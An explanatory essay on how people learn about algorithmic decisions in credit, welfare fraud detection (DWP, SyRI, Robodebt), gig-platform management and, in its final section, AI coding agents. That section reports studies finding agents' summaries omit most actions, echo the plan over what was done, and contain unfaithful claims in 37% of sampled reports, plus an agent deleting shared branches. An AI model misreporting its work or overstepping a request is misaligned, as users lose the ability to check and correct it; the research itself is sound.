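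For existing customers, a lender must give reasons if it closes an account or cuts one person's limit, but not if it makes the same change for all or nearly all accounts of that type. It doesn't have to explain an increase. In the PYMNTS survey, roughly four in ten cardholders had received a higher limit in the past year, and 56% of those increases came without a request, so lenders had raised the limits of about 22% of cardholders unprompted. Their software may well have evaluated many of the other cardholders without raising their limits. Because those customers hadn't requested an increase, the lender didn't have to send them a refusal notice.

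## Welfare and fraud-detection systems that claimants do not know about

When software picks a benefit claimant for a fraud check, she gets a letter or an online message that usually just asks for documents. The agency has not refused her anything yet, so it has no refusal to explain, and she may never learn why it chose her. In the United States, by contrast, a lender that rejects a loan application must send the applicant a letter giving the main reasons.

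### From data matching to a stopped payment

Data matching compares what a claimant has declared with other organisations' records, for example the savings on her claim form with the tax authority's records of her accounts. A mismatch may point to fraud, an honest mistake or an out-of-date record. *Risky business*, an article by Stevens for welfare advisers, reports that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the main working-age benefit, Universal Credit, said in March 2022 that it had more than 600 matching rules.

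A risk model uses patterns in past claims, so it can flag a claim without a mismatch. The DWP's Advances model scores people who ask for an advance, a repayable sum to live on until their first Universal Credit payment arrives. The barristers' magazine Counsel explains that the department trained the model on past fraudulent claims, and that the model flags anyone who scores above a threshold. A member of staff then reviews the request and decides whether to pay.

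That member of staff doesn't know about the score either. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department's entry in a public register of government algorithms, states that referrals carry no risk rating and don't show that they came from the model. The department also mixes in requests from a control group. These precautions are sensible, because an employee who saw a high score might look for reasons to refuse, but they also mean that the person reviewing a claimant's request can't tell her why it is under review.

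The DWP may review the claims of people already receiving Universal Credit through a Targeted Case Review, and it has used data matching to help pick those claims. The claimant gets a message in her online account asking for documents and a phone interview, according to *Managing your Universal Credit (UC) claim*, a guide by the charity Turn2us. In *UC Reviews*, a post on an advisers' forum, Evenson described a client whose message said only "we are reviewing your claim". The adviser couldn't tell whether it was a random spot check.

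Claimants form folk theories about these reviews, much as Facebook users do about their feeds. In *Claimant Reviews*, a thread on the disability charity Scope's forum, one person thought the department chose people at random. Another, a parent, suspected it had picked their son's claim because the tax authority had passed on details of his savings account, whose balance had grown since the family declared it. Both theories are plausible. Stevens's *DWP's Targeted Case Review* reports that early reviews found mistakes in 32% of awards, about the same rate as the department finds in random samples, although it had started with lower-risk cases.

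A review can go beyond a request for bank statements and stop a claimant's payments. In May 2020, the DWP set up a team to deal with organised criminals exploiting relaxed checks during the pandemic. By February 2022, the team had suspended 174,000 claims and restored 5,346, or about 3%. Many of the rest may have been fraudulent, but some honest claimants probably struggled to get their money back. One woman represented by a charity waited six weeks after her suspension before anyone asked her for information. She replied within days and asked for updates more than 30 times, but after six months she still had no payments. Unlike the department's ordinary suspension letters, its letters in suspected fraud cases did not invite people to get in touch if they faced hardship.

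The DWP later stopped routinely suspending claims that its software had flagged. A senior official told MPs that the change followed feedback from claimants and politicians, according to *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*, a 2024 BBC report.

### Why most of the people flagged may be honest

Fraud is rare enough that even a good model will flag more honest people than fraudsters. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 claimants are committing fraud, and that a model catches 70% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else:

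| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fraudulent** | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| **Honest** | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| **Total** | 5,650 | 94,350 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,650 people flagged, 4,950 (88%) did nothing wrong. The model is still useful to the agency, because 12.4% of the flagged claims are fraudulent, compared with 1% of all claims. None of the 5,650 can tell from the letter that they were selected because of a score. The honest claimants are the least able to guess this, because they have nothing to hide that might explain their selection.

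The DWP says the Advances model is about three times as good at finding fraud as a random sample, well short of the twelvefold improvement in this example. It estimates that fraud and error accounted for between £0 and £60 million of the £800 million it paid in advances in 2024–25, or up to 7.5%. As a rough guide, if 7.5% of all requests were fraudulent, 22.5% of flagged requests would be, and more than three-quarters of the people flagged would be honest. The department withholds how many requests the model flags, so outsiders can't calculate the share accurately.

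For most honest people, a flag on an advance request does little harm. When staff approve a request that the model has flagged, the median delay is one day. However, some people may wait much longer, and people ask for advances because they need money soon.

### How many people have heard of AI in welfare

The best evidence on public awareness is *How do people feel about AI?*, a survey of 3,513 UK residents by two British research bodies, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. NatCen did the fieldwork in October and November 2024, using a panel it had recruited by random sampling, and 62% of the people it invited took part. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* describes the method.

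Only 18% of respondents had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for welfare benefits, the lowest figure among the eight uses in the survey, and 24% had heard of it being used to judge whether someone would repay a loan. Far more had heard of driverless cars (93%), though few are likely to have ridden in one, and of facial recognition in policing (90%). Even the 18% figure may be too high, because the question mentioned this use of AI.

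The survey covers only level one, awareness that such systems exist. The researchers didn't ask people whether AI had ever assessed them for a benefit or a loan, because they expected people would find it hard to say. Assessing eligibility also differs slightly from detecting fraud, so someone who knows that software checks claims for fraud might have answered no.

Between the 2022–23 survey and this one, the share of people concerned about AI in welfare rose from 44% to 59%, the largest increase for any use. The Ada Lovelace Institute advises caution in comparing the two, because the earlier survey left out Northern Ireland and the samples differed in other ways. Awareness seems to have barely changed. Most of the concern came from people who had just learned of the practice, since those who had already heard of it would account for only 18 of the 59 percentage points even if all of them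 were concerned.

The Institute doesn't seem to have repeated the awareness question. TechRound describes a later poll in which 89% supported an independent AI regulator, but that poll was about regulation.

### SyRI and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands had two systems that people often confuse. One, SyRI (System Risk Indication), let public bodies combine records on work, tax, housing, debt and benefits to find people who might be committing fraud. It had a legal basis from 2014, and agencies used it on specific neighbourhoods, most of them poor.

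Anyone could know that SyRI existed, because parliament had passed the law behind it and the government announced each project in its official gazette. But nothing required officials to tell a resident that the software had produced a risk report on her. She could ask whether the register of reports included her, though she might have had no reason to. The plaintiffs in the case against the state were therefore civil rights groups, a trade union and two well-known writers, rather than claimants who had discovered their own scores.

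On 5 February 2020, about six years after the law took effect, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to private life. The state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people might otherwise adjust their behaviour. The court accepted fighting fraud as a legitimate aim but found the system too opaque for anyone to check whether the interference with privacy was justified.

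In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and often demanded that they repay years of childcare allowance. From 2013, it used a risk model to choose applications for staff to check. For a time, one of the model's factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

The parents knew that they had lost their allowance long before they knew about the model. In 2014, Eva González Pérez, a lawyer in Eindhoven, noticed that many parents using her husband's childminding agency had lost their allowance at the same time. The national ombudsman criticised the tax authority in 2017, and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws uncovered much of the rest over the next two years. In July 2020, seven years after the model came into use, the Dutch data protection authority published its findings on the use of nationality, including in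 the model. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

But people, rather than software, picked some of the victims. In the Eindhoven case, a team of fraud investigators targeted the agency's customers as a group. A parent there who blamed the risk model would have been wrong about how officials found her, though they had still treated her unfairly. Much of the harm came from people and rules, including reclaiming a whole year's allowance over a small error.

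### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used arithmetic rather than machine learning. From 2015, the welfare agency divided people's yearly earnings from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the earnings they had reported while receiving benefits. By late 2016, the agency had automated most of the process.

Averaging misstates fortnightly earnings for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and correctly reports no earnings for the 13 fortnights she spends on benefits. Her yearly income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. She therefore appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, and unless she can prove otherwise, the agency demands part of her benefits back.

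The recipients discovered this themselves, within months of the automated letters going out in large numbers. They had an advantage over the Dutch parents because they could compare the specific sum demanded with their old payslips. They also shared their stories, including on a volunteer website called Not My Debt. Newspapers were covering the scheme by the start of 2017.

It took much longer for people to learn that the debts were unlawful. In March 2017, a tribunal member, Terry Carney, decided that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The agency did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients had no easy way to find out about the ruling. The government did not concede the point in court until November 2019, in a case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato. A judge later put the unlawful debts at more than A$1.7 billion, claimed from about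 433,000 people. A royal commission found in 2023 that officials had received legal advice in 2014, before the scheme began, that it would need a change in the law.

### The UK's fraud models

The DWP launched the Advances model in 2021, and outsiders learned about it mainly from auditors, MPs and charities. The department described its fairness checks in an annual report but did not publish the results, and the Public Law Project, a legal charity, complained about the omission. The charity then obtained an 11-page analysis under freedom of information law, as Computer Weekly reported in *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, says that the model scores about a million people a year and that the department went to court to try to keep details of its data risks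 secret.

The DWP published its own account, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), about four years after the launch. The model referred non-UK nationals for review more often than UK nationals, although staff rejected a similar share of referrals for both groups. It also made more referrals for some older age groups than for people aged 35 to 44, but fewer of those referrals were correct. A claimant could not have noticed either pattern from their own case. The DWP saw "minimal concerns" of unfair treatment but promised to retrain the model.

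According to the same document, the department informs claimants through its general privacy policy, which says that the department may use their data to prevent fraud and mentions artificial intelligence as one method. A claimant who reads the policy could reach level one and perhaps level two, but she won't learn whether a model flagged her.

Some claimants exposed a possible problem with the separate programme of suspensions. In January 2022, the MP Kate Osamor told Parliament that 29 of her constituents, all Bulgarian, had lost their payments, some for as long as 11 months. Like the Eindhoven lawyer, she could compare cases, while each constituent knew about only one suspension. The DWP said that nationality played no part in its risk scores and that it had no figures on the nationality of the people whose payments it suspended. As Stevens noted at the time, it was unclear whether the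 department was already using automated scoring, so these cases can't show what effect software had.

Official answers can still leave people with the wrong impression. In October 2026, an MP asked how many claims AI or machine learning had referred for investigation. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records a minister's reply that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The Advances model does refer requests to staff because of suspected fraud, so the reply is accurate only if the staff's checks don't count as an investigation. A claimant could easily conclude from the reply that no model had assessed her.

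IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that the DWP is already testing an AI model to choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews, though staff still make every decision. The department had carried out over a million of these reviews by March 2025, according to its *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (2026), Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review and concluded that the scheme raises significant questions about fair process. Such interviews could also establish what claimants believe about how the department chose them.

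### Public registers of algorithms

Several governments now publish registers of the algorithms they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki started theirs in 2020, and the UK introduced a standard form for its records in 2021. Hardly any British agencies filled it in until the government made publication mandatory for departments in 2024. In *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Trendall (2026) counted 125 entries in the UK register by April 2026, including twelve from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). All but nine of the 125 had been published since the start of 2025.

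The register has grown quickly, but nobody seems to have counted how many systems it should contain, so its coverage is unknown. The duty to publish comes from government guidance and is not legally binding. Entries can also leave out a lot. The entry for the Advances model appeared in December 2025, more than four years after the launch, with 17 fields withheld, including the model's design, how often the department uses it and how much data it draws on.

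A register can also miss harmful systems if its scope is too narrow. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* tracks the statements that one Australian department publishes about its use of AI. The department now commits not to use AI for activities that significantly affect individuals. But statements about AI need not cover a scheme that relies on simple arithmetic, such as dividing a year's income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income.

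There is little sign that claimants use these registers. Journalists and charities do, and can usefully pass on what they find, but a claimant who is told only "we are reviewing your claim" has no reason to look for a register and wouldn't know which entry to read. If she found the right one, she would learn that the DWP uses a model for advances (level two) and that she can appeal in the usual way (part of level five), but she couldn't learn whether the model or the control group had led to her review. A line in the message would help her more than a longer register entry. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that people should know when automated tools play some part in a decision about them, because they need that information to exercise their rights.

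### The argument that disclosure helps fraudsters

The DWP withholds details of its model because it believes they could help people defraud it. Suppose a model gives extra weight to requests for an advance made within an hour of opening a claim. A criminal who knew this would wait until the next day, and the department would lose a useful signal.

Fraud is a real threat. In the first year and a half after the DWP let people apply for advances online, it suspected fraud in 100,000 claims worth between £98 million and £147 million, according to National Audit Office figures cited by Trendall. The department also can't safely publish factors just because honest people can't change them. Fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, as the DWP points out, and someone who invents an identity can also choose its age.

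This is a good argument for keeping the factors and the threshold secret, but a weaker one for telling claimants nothing. Telling claimants that software helped to select their claim doesn't reveal why it was selected. It could help a gang that submits many requests a little, since the gang could separate the model's choices from the random ones and look for what the model's choices had in common. The department could avoid this by telling everyone under review that it chooses some claims with a model and some at random.

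The argument also fits some of the withheld fields better than others. It is hard to see how a fraudster would benefit from knowing how much data is behind the model. Selman complains that nobody can easily test such redactions. People can appeal against a refusal under freedom of information law, but the register has no such procedure, so departments risk "marking their own homework".

Secrecy about the model is easier to justify if it protects a large saving. The department told MPs that the Advances model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying around 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. The department attributes most of the fall in fraud to its other controls.

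One compromise is to show the details to an independent body in confidence. The IMA (2026), a watchdog that protects the rights of EU citizens living in the UK, saw classified information about the Advances model and reported that it does not use nationality, or anything similar, as a risk factor. This is compatible with the higher referral rate for non-UK nationals, because other factors can be more common among them. The public has to trust the watchdog, but that is better than relying on the department alone.

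An inspector who examines the model still won't notice that one claimant's file contains somebody else's bank account or an employer's mistake. The claimant is most likely to spot the error, but she can do so only if the agency tells her which record it is relying on. Disclosing the record would tell a fraudster something about her own case, but not how the model scores anyone else.

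## What gig workers work out about dispatch, pay and discipline

Drivers for ride-hailing apps can hardly miss the software that manages them, whereas a benefit claimant may never suspect that software flagged her. The software offers drivers each trip, shows them the pay and can lock them out of their accounts. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) of Human Rights Watch write in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that this kind of algorithmic management began in ride-hailing and food delivery and has spread to cleaning, care work and translation. They put the number of people in the European Union who work through apps at about 43 million.

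Gig workers therefore reach the first two levels of awareness almost automatically. They also have a strong reason to go further, because a driver who knew why her friends get better trips could earn more.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) recounts two early studies of drivers. In 2015, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues studied how drivers used online forums to make sense of how algorithms allocated work. A year later, Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark argued that Uber controlled its drivers partly by knowing more than they did and partly through how it talked about technology and algorithms. At that time, drivers could at least work out their pay with a calculator.

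### Dispatch

De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* explains that when passengers request cars, Uber's software groups the closest drivers and passengers into a batch and looks for the best matches. A driver sees the trip she is offered, but not who else was in the batch, which trips they got or what the software counts as a good match.

This can mislead her even when the software treats everyone alike. Suppose it simply keeps total waiting time as low as possible, and two drivers and two passengers are in the batch:

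| | To passenger 1 | To passenger 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver A** | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| **Driver B** | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |

If each passenger got the closest free driver, starting with passenger 1, driver A would reach passenger 1 in 2 minutes and driver B would reach passenger 2 in 9, for a total wait of 11 minutes. Swapping the drivers makes each wait 3 minutes, for a total of 6, so the software sends driver B to passenger 1. Driver A, who was closer to passenger 1, may conclude that the app is punishing her.

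Many drivers suspect that the dispatch system punishes them for declining trips. One driver told Binns and colleagues that when no offers came, he wondered whether the system was ignoring him because he had just rejected two, and felt he should accept the next one even if it didn't suit him. Drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. A belief like this changes how people work even if it is wrong. It is also plausible, since a court in Bologna ruled in 2020 that the delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully cut riders' access to shifts when they missed work, even if they were ill or on strike.

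### Pay

Uber drivers in the UK could easily check their pay under the company's original system. The fare depended on time and distance, and Uber kept 20%, later 25%. At 25%, the driver received £15 of a £20 fare.

Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and across the rest of the country by that summer. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary independently. The calculation uses the pick-up and drop-off points, the time, the probability that the passenger or driver will cancel, and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose. Before accepting a trip, drivers see what they would be paid but not what the passenger is paying, and Uber forbids them to ask.

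Since December 2024, the app has shown drivers Uber's average share of fares for each week. This hides the differences between trips. If Uber keeps £1 of a £10 fare and £14 of a £40 fare, the driver learns only that it kept 30% overall.

Some researchers think that pay now depends on who the driver is. *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, by the law professor Veena Dubal (2023), describes companies using detailed data to set hourly pay that is unpredictable, variable and personalised. Uber's chief executive told investors in February 2024 that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour.

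But "individually set pay" can mean that the software calculates pay separately for each trip, which Uber clearly does, or that it offers two drivers different amounts for the same trip. The chief executive's remark is compatible with the second meaning but doesn't establish it, because Uber could use what it knows about drivers only to choose which trips to offer them. Drivers can't easily test this by comparing prices, as the Instacart shoppers did, because the software matches each passenger with one driver.

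TUC (2026), a report by Britain's trade union federation, says workers sometimes don't know what a job will pay when they have to decide whether to accept it. Uber says it shows all its drivers their potential earnings for a trip before they decide.

### Deactivation

Platforms discipline workers mainly by deactivating their accounts, temporarily or permanently. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber has suspended drivers when its systems flagged them as taking detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they didn't mean to complete. Low customer ratings can also end a driver's work on the app.

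A deactivated driver knows about the decision but may not know who or what made it. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes several court cases brought by drivers in which Uber said that its fraud software had applied dozens of rules and that two employees had then made the final decision. The drivers had received only a notice saying that they had committed fraud, and nobody at Uber had spoken to them.

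Even regulators and Uber disagree about which deactivations involved a person. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over incidents between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority, says that no human was involved when Uber deactivated drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, or temporarily or permanently for low ratings. Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations. It also calls the fine disproportionate, arguing that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

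The Dutch authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about its automated decisions. The investigation began with a joint complaint from 171 French drivers. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

This uncertainty also affects surveys. Nearly a third of the platform workers Human Rights Watch surveyed in Texas said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. The workers could tell that they had lost access and got it back, but some may have blamed an algorithm for an employee's decision.

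### How drivers investigate

The easiest method is to compare screens with other drivers. Domingo, a driver whose story opens Dubal's *The House Always Wins*, was one trip short of a $100 bonus for completing 96 rides. Some weeks he got no bonus offer, although his friends did. By comparing offers, they could tell that Uber treated them differently, but not why. Forums let drivers compare notes with many more people, although the drivers who post may be those with the most complaints.

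Some British drivers asked passengers what they had paid, before Uber banned the practice. One learned that his passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32. This is solid evidence about one fare, but a driver who asks mainly when a trip seems badly paid will mostly find fares where the driver's share was small.

Drivers also experiment, for instance by accepting every offer for a week to see whether better trips follow, but earnings vary so much that a short test can mislead them. Suppose that accepting everything raises a driver's pay by £1 an hour, and that her hourly pay varies randomly from week to week with a standard deviation of £4. The difference between two weeks then has a standard deviation of £4 × √2, or about £5.66. If she compares one ordinary week with one week of accepting everything, there is a 43% chance that she will earn less per hour while accepting everything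 and wrongly conclude that doing so lowers her pay.

If 200 drivers each ran the same experiment and averaged their results, the standard deviation of the average would be £5.66 ÷ √200, or £0.40, and the chance of the wrong answer would fall below 1%. Half of them should accept everything in the first week and half in the second, so that a holiday or a train strike that raises everyone's pay in one week doesn't distort the comparison.

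Even this works only if the effect is similar for everyone. If the software rewarded half the drivers for accepting everything and penalised the other half by the same amount, the average effect would be zero, and the group would wrongly conclude that accepting everything made no difference. The drivers would have to keep each person's results separate and find out what the rewarded drivers had in common. If the company changed its rules halfway through, they would have to start again.

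*Data-access requests* give drivers information that the app doesn't show. People in the UK and the EU can demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. A driver who asks Uber typically gets 40 to 45 files, which are hard to interpret without help. The files include passengers' fares but no trip IDs, so Binns and colleagues had to match fares to payments by timestamp.

Drivers can then pool their files. Two American projects have done something similar with data workers contributed themselves. Shipt Calculator let delivery workers track and share their pay, and showed that a new pay algorithm had affected them inconsistently. FairFare estimates Uber's cut in the US and influenced a Colorado law that requires platforms to tell drivers about the fare, distance and direction of a ride before they accept it.

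### What 258 drivers' records revealed

The Oxford team worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit organisation that requests data on drivers' behalf. The researchers obtained records of more than 1.5 million trips that 258 UK drivers had made between 2016 and 2024, and chose what to measure after discussing early graphs with 15 drivers. They compared average pay in the year before dynamic pricing with the year after:

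| Average hourly pay | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers, including time spent waiting for trips | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| All drivers, only from accepting a trip to drop-off | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| 114 drivers who worked throughout, including waiting | £18.52 | £17.07 |

All the figures are before costs such as fuel and insurance. The paper says the fall was larger for the 114 drivers than for everyone, but its figures show the reverse. The researchers may have adjusted only the first two rows for inflation.

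Of the 114 drivers, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before. None of the 93 could have discovered this pattern from their own payslips, because a fall in one driver's pay could equally have come from a bad year for everyone or from the hours that driver chose.

The drivers at the workshop thought that Uber was keeping more than the 25% it claimed. They were right about just over half of the drivers in the records, since only 46% still received 75% or more of their fares on average. Uber's cut from the median driver rose from 25% to 29%, but the mean stayed at 25%, as Uber said. This can happen if, for example, Uber keeps 5% of one driver's fares and 29%, 29%, 30% and 32% of four others', which gives a median of 29% and a mean of 25%. On some trips, Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more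 than the passenger had paid.

Uber also kept a larger share of more expensive fares, and drivers earned less per minute on those trips. After paying drivers, Uber kept an average of £11.70 for each hour they spent on a trip, 38% more than the £8.47 it kept between 2020 and early 2022. Inflation may explain part of this increase, since the paper doesn't mention adjusting for it here.

Some drivers also predicted a split between experienced drivers, who would turn down bad offers, and newcomers, who would take poorly paid trips. The records contradicted this. The 93 who lost and the 21 who gained had similar years of experience, and drivers who joined after the change earned more per hour than those who had been there all along. Those who did well had accepted slightly more trips. But accepting more trips may not have raised their pay, since a driver who gets better offers has less reason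 to decline them.

The researchers also tested whether drivers' past experience had become useless. They trained models to predict pay from more than 60 facts about each trip, such as distance and time of day, and tested them on trips from later years. They scored the predictions with R², where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 for 2023. A model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 for 2024, so drivers could probably have learned the new patterns over time, at least until the next change.

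The score of −54 probably exaggerates how much pay had changed. A model trained on trips from 2017 scored 0.79 for 2023 and 0.83 for 2024, which would be odd if the old patterns no longer held. Uber also changed the contents of its files in early 2022 and again around the switch to dynamic pricing, which may have distorted the predictions of models trained on the years in between.

Uber told the BBC that it did not recognise the figures and that some of the claims were "totally false". It said its average share had been stable for several years but could vary between weeks and drivers (BBC, *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*). That is compatible with the Oxford result for the mean, but it doesn't address the finding that most drivers in the sample now get a smaller share.

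The sample is tiny compared with the 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and drivers who sign up with a campaigning organisation may have had more problems than others. Demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed during the period, so the researchers can't establish that dynamic pricing caused the fall in hourly pay. The findings about Uber's share are firmer, because the share could not vary from trip to trip under the old system.

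By pooling their records, drivers have learned more about what happened to their pay than about why. Even with these records, the researchers found only small differences between the drivers who gained and those who lost, and could not identify which facts about a driver, if any, the software used.

Worker Info Exchange's international foundation is now using similar records in court. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay as UK drivers claim £5,300* (Richardson, 2026) reports that the foundation brought a collective action against Uber in Amsterdam in September 2026 on behalf of drivers in seven countries. WIE International's summary of the claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, gives preliminary estimates by the consultancy Oxera that 66.7% of drivers in its UK data lost income, by an average of £5,337 a year, and that 48% in its Dutch data did, by an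 average of €7,508. These estimates come from the claimant's side, and they imply that about half the Dutch drivers didn't lose income.

### The Amsterdam rulings of 2023

Drivers from the UK and Portugal had already sued Uber and its Indian competitor Ola under the GDPR, the data protection law that also covers European credit scores, for information about how the companies managed them. They could sue in Amsterdam because Uber has its European headquarters there and Ola has a Dutch subsidiary.

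Drivers who asked Uber for their data got little at first. In 2021, a lower court rejected the argument that Uber had suspended drivers without human input and required the drivers to make more specific requests for their data, according to Vice's *Landmark Ruling Forces Uber to Share Data With Drivers in the Netherlands*. This is hard to do, because a driver can't ask for a score she doesn't know exists.

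On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with drivers in a case about Uber's matching, upfront prices and ratings, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court held that Uber must give drivers enough information to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it. It also ruled that a PDF doesn't count as machine-readable data, which matters to anyone who wants to pool data from thousands of trips. In the Ola case, WageIndicator reports, drivers won similar access to information about their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and how the company allocated rides.

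The third case concerned deactivations. The court found that Uber had not shown that its employees' review was much more than a "purely symbolic act", WageIndicator reports. It also refused to let Uber withhold relevant information as a trade secret, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber had to tell the drivers which factors it had considered and roughly how much each had counted. When American lenders refuse someone, they don't have to reveal how much each factor counted.

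Drivers who won the right to an explanation did not immediately get one. In October 2023, a judge found that Uber had told two of the drivers more about the human review but nothing about the automated part of the decision. She ordered Uber to pay them €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply, and wrote that the company might be withholding information deliberately to protect its business model. The drivers' union ADCU quotes her ruling in its statement *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. The 2026 collective action alleges that drivers still don't know which data Uber uses, what it concludes about them or how this affects their income.

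### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) has since set rules specifically for this kind of work. Platforms will have to tell workers if automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and explain significant decisions such as suspending an account. Mondaq's *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms and Individuals Working for Them* adds that platforms must also inform workers' representatives and the authorities. Workers can ask for a human to review significant decisions, and only a human may suspend or dismiss them.

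Two other duties should make it easier for workers to investigate together. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems, so drivers may no longer have to infer a new pay rule from their falling income. Platforms must also provide a private channel for workers to contact each other; currently, a driver who wants to compare offers with 200 colleagues has to find them first.

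Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted their laws by 1 December, and the fourth appears to be Lithuania, judging by *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Simet and Bacciarelli found that about half of the countries still without a law on 1 December were debating one, while eight, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft. Poland had produced its draft only that autumn, after many months of waiting (Kowalik, 2026, *Polska zmaga się z unijną dyrektywą o pracy platformowej*).

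The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that are late, but a courier still won't learn from this how an app sets her pay. If her country has no national law yet, she generally can't enforce the directive against a private platform, because directives bind governments rather than companies. She can still request her data under the GDPR, as the drivers in Amsterdam did. The UK drivers in the Oxford study have similar data rights, but the directive won't cover their work because the UK has left the EU.

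## What users know of the actions AI agents take for them

People who start an AI agent know it is acting for them and can usually open a record of each step, whereas gig workers have to infer what a platform's software did by looking at their pay and the jobs it offers them. But users may still not know how the agent interpreted their request, which actions it took or what those actions changed.

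Most of the evidence concerns programmers who use agents that read, edit and run code, such as Claude Code from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's interface for outside developers.

### One task from instruction to log

Suppose a woman who runs an online shop asks a coding agent to show customers the delivery cost before they pay. The details here are invented:

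| Stage | What happens | What she may not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | She types one sentence | Which gaps in her request the agent filled, and how |
| Plan | The agent lists five steps | Whether it will keep to them |
| Actions | It reads 30 files, edits 6 and runs 25 commands | Most of these, unless she watches |
| Approval prompts | It asks her before 4 of the commands | What the commands do, if she can't read code |
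| Summary | It reports that delivery costs now appear and all tests pass | That it also changed how the shop rounds prices, and that no test covers orders from abroad |
| Log | It leaves a list of all 61 actions | Which of the 61 matter |

A user and an agent can understand the same instruction differently. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate versions of a project's code. The agent began deleting branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

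The log contains much of what the summary omits, but users learn it only if they read the log. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found in three user studies that people had trouble checking an agent's work from a basic list of its actions. A better interface for finding errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. The last of these studies had only 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

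### What summaries leave out and get wrong

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' plans, logs and final messages in a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions, which developers had recorded while working on their own projects. In sessions where the agent took any action, it took 65 on average, and its final message mentioned about one in eleven. When the researchers gave a language model only the final message and asked what kinds of action the agent had taken, the model recovered roughly a fifth of the log.

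Any useful summary omits some details, and these figures probably overstate how much the agents left out. The researchers matched each statement to at most one action, so "I updated all six pages" would count as covering only one edit. They also compared only the last message with the log of the whole session, although the agent may have described earlier work in earlier messages.

Two other results are more worrying for users who rely on summaries. The share of actions mentioned was about the same whether or not the session later needed human correction, so users can't tell from a short summary that something went wrong. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its summary tended to resemble the plan instead of what the agent had done. The shop owner could read the plan, then a matching summary, and wrongly conclude that everything had gone as intended.

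Summaries can also be wrong. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from the same collection against the agents' records and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37%, 95% confidence interval roughly 33% to 42%). They counted claims that went beyond the evidence as unfaithful, such as saying that a fix worked without having established it, and some of those may have been true.

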